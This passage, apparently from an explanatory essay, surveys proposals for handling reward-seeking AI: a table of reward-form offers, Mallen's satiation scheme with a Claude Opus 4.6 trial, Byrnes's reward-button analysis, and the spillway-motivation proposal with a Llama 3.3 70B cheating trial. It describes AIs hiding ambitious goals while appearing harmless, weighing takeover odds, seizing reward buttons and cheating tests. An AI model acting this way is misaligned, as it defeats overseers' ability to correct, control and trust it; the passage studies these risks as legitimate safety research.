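|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical signal | Refuses | Accepts if it counts circuits | Refuses | Refuses |
| A stored value, with 1 as the top mark | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts if it wants the value to last |
| A high return | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| The number itself, as large as possible | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, and would pay to avoid it |

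The agent that wants a high return expects 1,000 from the shorter episode and 0.99 × 2,000 = 1,980 from the longer one, so it accepts the longer episode. If it discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99, the extra steps add almost nothing, while the risk lowers its expected return of almost 100 by about 1, so it refuses. The agent that wants the largest number can write a vastly larger one in the wider field, and would lose nearly everything it has if its score were permanently 1.0.

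An agent that refuses all four offers might want a single circuit to reach its top state once, or it might not care about reward at all. The developers could tell these apart by announcing that only one of the circuit, the field and the return can have its top value, and letting the agent pick. Each kind of reward-seeker should pick the one it values, and should be willing to give up something small to do so.

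The test is least reliable for the goal that would matter most, getting the largest possible number. A container has little memory, so an agent with this goal could do far better by refusing the wider field, appearing harmless and waiting for access to a data center. It would reveal the goal only if it cared just about the number it could reach during the test. A language model with only a loose idea of scoring well might also have no settled preference among these offers. Its answers would then depend on how the developers worded them.

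### Paying an AI what it wants

If an AI's wants are cheap, developers could simply meet them. Mallen set out a way to do this in March 2026, in the essay on satiation for Redwood Research. Developers take a task like those the AI will do in ordinary use. They fix a neutral outcome for an AI they catch misbehaving, such as no payment or the average reward from recent training. Then they look for a sure payment S that the AI values as much as a gamble. The gamble has a probability p of giving the AI whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise gives it the neutral outcome:

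u(S) = p × u(best cheap outcome) + (1 − p) × u(neutral outcome)

Here u is how much the AI values an outcome, and Mallen's example uses p = 0.99. Suppose the coding agent wants a high return, values it in proportion to its size, and has a neutral outcome of 0.6. The gamble is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.996, so the developers have to guarantee the AI a score of 0.996. They repeat this for different kinds of task, then give the AI S throughout deployment as long as it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

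The gamble represents subversion. An AI rewarded in this way should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success exceeds p times its confidence that the developers will keep rewarding it. If it is 80% confident, that threshold is about 79%. Mallen points out that an AI may treat a lottery with stated odds differently from uncertainty about its own abilities, and that current models often seem overconfident about what they can do.

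Satiation suits the coding agent if it wants one field to read 1.0, one circuit to reach its top state, or a perfect return on one episode. In the last case, if the agent doesn't care which copy of the model is deployed, developers could run an update with a reward of 1 on a copy and never deploy that copy. Satiation works less well if the agent wants its field to read 1.0 forever, because developers have little control over the distant future. Developers also can't calibrate a want that they can meet only once. For example, if an AI wants its weights stored permanently, they can't honestly make that offer repeatedly on different terms.

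For an agent that wants an ever larger number, the procedure fails because the gamble offers only the best outcome developers can cheaply provide, and this agent wants far more. Suppose the most that developers will offer is a gigabyte filled with ones. An agent that values every bit equally would accept a guaranteed 0.99 gigabytes instead of the gamble. But it would still attempt a takeover with a one-in-a-million chance of success if it expected success to give it more than a million gigabytes, which a large data center can hold. An agent that values the number in proportion to its size would accept much worse odds for much less memory. A larger offer makes a takeover attempt less attractive but never removes the motive, unless the agent is one of the capped ones that don't care about larger numbers.

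Mallen thinks the biggest obstacle is finding out what an AI wants. The AI may not expect developers to give it what they promise, or may fear that they would disapprove of what it wants and trust it less. Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6. The model could choose a certain $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for doing the task well, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation it reluctantly took the donation, but Mallen had mistakenly made that option at least as good as the gamble. In the other it declined to choose. The summary of its reasoning included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up," which suggests that it saw such a desire as something to deny.

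*Making deals with AIs* describes a tournament that offered models a bounty for reporting their own misalignment. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that people could prompt it to write biased content. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported, among other things, that it makes up facts and that wanting the bounty was itself a subtle form of scheming. The organizers paid for these reports but considered the faults relatively minor. The reports could describe almost any language model, so they are weak evidence of what either model would do if it controlled its reward.

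Mallen calls satiation "not an indefinitely scalable solution," because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be almost certain that a takeover would succeed, and would then have little reason to rely on developers to satisfy it. Satiation can also backfire before AIs are that powerful. If 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, satisfying the easy part leaves the ambitious part to drive its behavior, although the AI would still be more afraid of getting caught than a pure schemer. Satiated AIs may also work less hard, and training them to try harder might bring back the desire that satiation had quieted.

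### A button on the wall

Developers could try to give an AI a want that they know how to satisfy, instead of finding out what training has made it want. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes examines the crudest version, in which developers get an AI addicted to a button and promise to press it in return for work. For example, they might give the AI $100,000 and promise to press the button if it turns this into $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, they would wait a year before pressing the button so that they could check for lawbreaking.

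Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because a capable enough AI would seize the button and would probably want to wipe out most or all people to keep them from interfering. Byrnes analyzes it anyway, partly because others will be tempted to try it, and partly because it might serve as a first stage in which the AI earns presses by working out a better way to align AIs. Byrnes still expects that to fail, because the AI could offer a convincing but wrong proposal, and subverting the setup is probably easier than solving alignment. Having a second copy of the AI criticize the proposal doesn't help much, since both copies would gain from getting control of the buttons.

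This method gives the AI the first of the four goals, a physical signal, and works only while the AI can't reach that signal itself. An agent that wants a stored value or a high return would work for a press only if the press raised its score. For an agent that wants the largest possible number, a press worth one point is negligible compared with the number it could write if it controlled the machine.

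Bostrom's scheme of secret number sequences, which Byrnes quotes, limits how much the AI can want. The first sequence gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. After two it has 99.99%, so hoarding more sequences would be worth almost nothing to it. If rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next sequence and cooperating carried less than 1%, it would always cooperate. Byrnes objects that part of the scheme requires giving an AI an exact utility function, which developers can't do with today's training.

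A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that even a button could produce an open-ended goal, because an AI that had experienced presses of different strengths might aim for a state beyond any real press. Byrnes replied that an AI that keeps learning would soon find that only the actual button satisfies it. His reply is reasonable as long as the button stays connected to the original reward function, but an AI that had taken over could change that function.

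### A motive designed to be harmless

In Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Woodruff and Mallen propose choosing the model's motive more carefully. Developers would teach the model a harmless motive for cheating in advance, for example with documents that describe it. The name comes from a dam's spillway, which releases excess water through a safe channel. Developers can't make every grader perfect, so training will sometimes reward cheating. If the model already has a harmless motive that explains the cheating, training may strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one.

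The motive is to score well on the current task, and it has several safety features. A guaranteed top score satisfies it completely, and it stays stable as the model reflects and learns. The model also believes what developers tell it about scoring and ignores rewards that outsiders offer. Because many training scenarios deceive the model, Woodruff and Mallen would reserve part of the prompt for literally true statements, so that the model has reason to trust what developers say there. In deployment, the developers would set the scoring function to return the top score of 1 whatever the model does, and let the model read the function.

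The score in this proposal is whatever the developers' current scoring function would give the model's output, not a number stored somewhere, much as a student can take pride in having earned an A even if the teacher records a B. A model with this motive therefore gains nothing by editing a stored score or holding a circuit in its top state. It is closest to an agent that wants a high return on one episode, but its goal is "platonic" in Carlsmith's sense, and a score of 1 fully satisfies it. The proposal scales all training scores so that 1 is the highest, to try to keep the model from wanting an ever larger number. A model that came out of training wanting that anyway would not be satisfied by a guaranteed score of 1.

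Woodruff and Mallen list several drawbacks. Describing reward hacking as acceptable during training might lead to more of it. Some cheating may be a reflex that would continue even if the model were guaranteed its score. A model that pursues its score as a single coherent goal may be better at scheming than one with a collection of habits. They are least sure whether good motives would survive alongside the new motive, since a model that wanted only its score could behave well in safety training just to earn it.

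*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) reports a first trial with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI that wants a score of 1 and regards 1.5 as no better. They then showed it 200 examples of PRISM-4 cheating when it had no guaranteed score. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train it on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only cheating could earn the reward. Finally, they told the model its score would be 1 whatever it did and gave it new problems.

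| Preparation | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Documents and 200 examples | About 10% |
| Documents only | About 100% |
| Best general instruction to cheat during training | About 50% |
| Instruction naming the exact method of cheating | About 0% |

The last two rows are forms of inoculation prompting. The researchers call the comparison unfair because those models had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The 200 examples also used the same kind of cheating that the later training rewarded, and developers might not know in advance what kind that will be. When it had no guaranteed score, the trained model cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, which PRISM-4 would have solved honestly, so it had not fully absorbed the motive. The trial measured only how often the model cheated, and didn't test whether it would turn down a score of 1.5.
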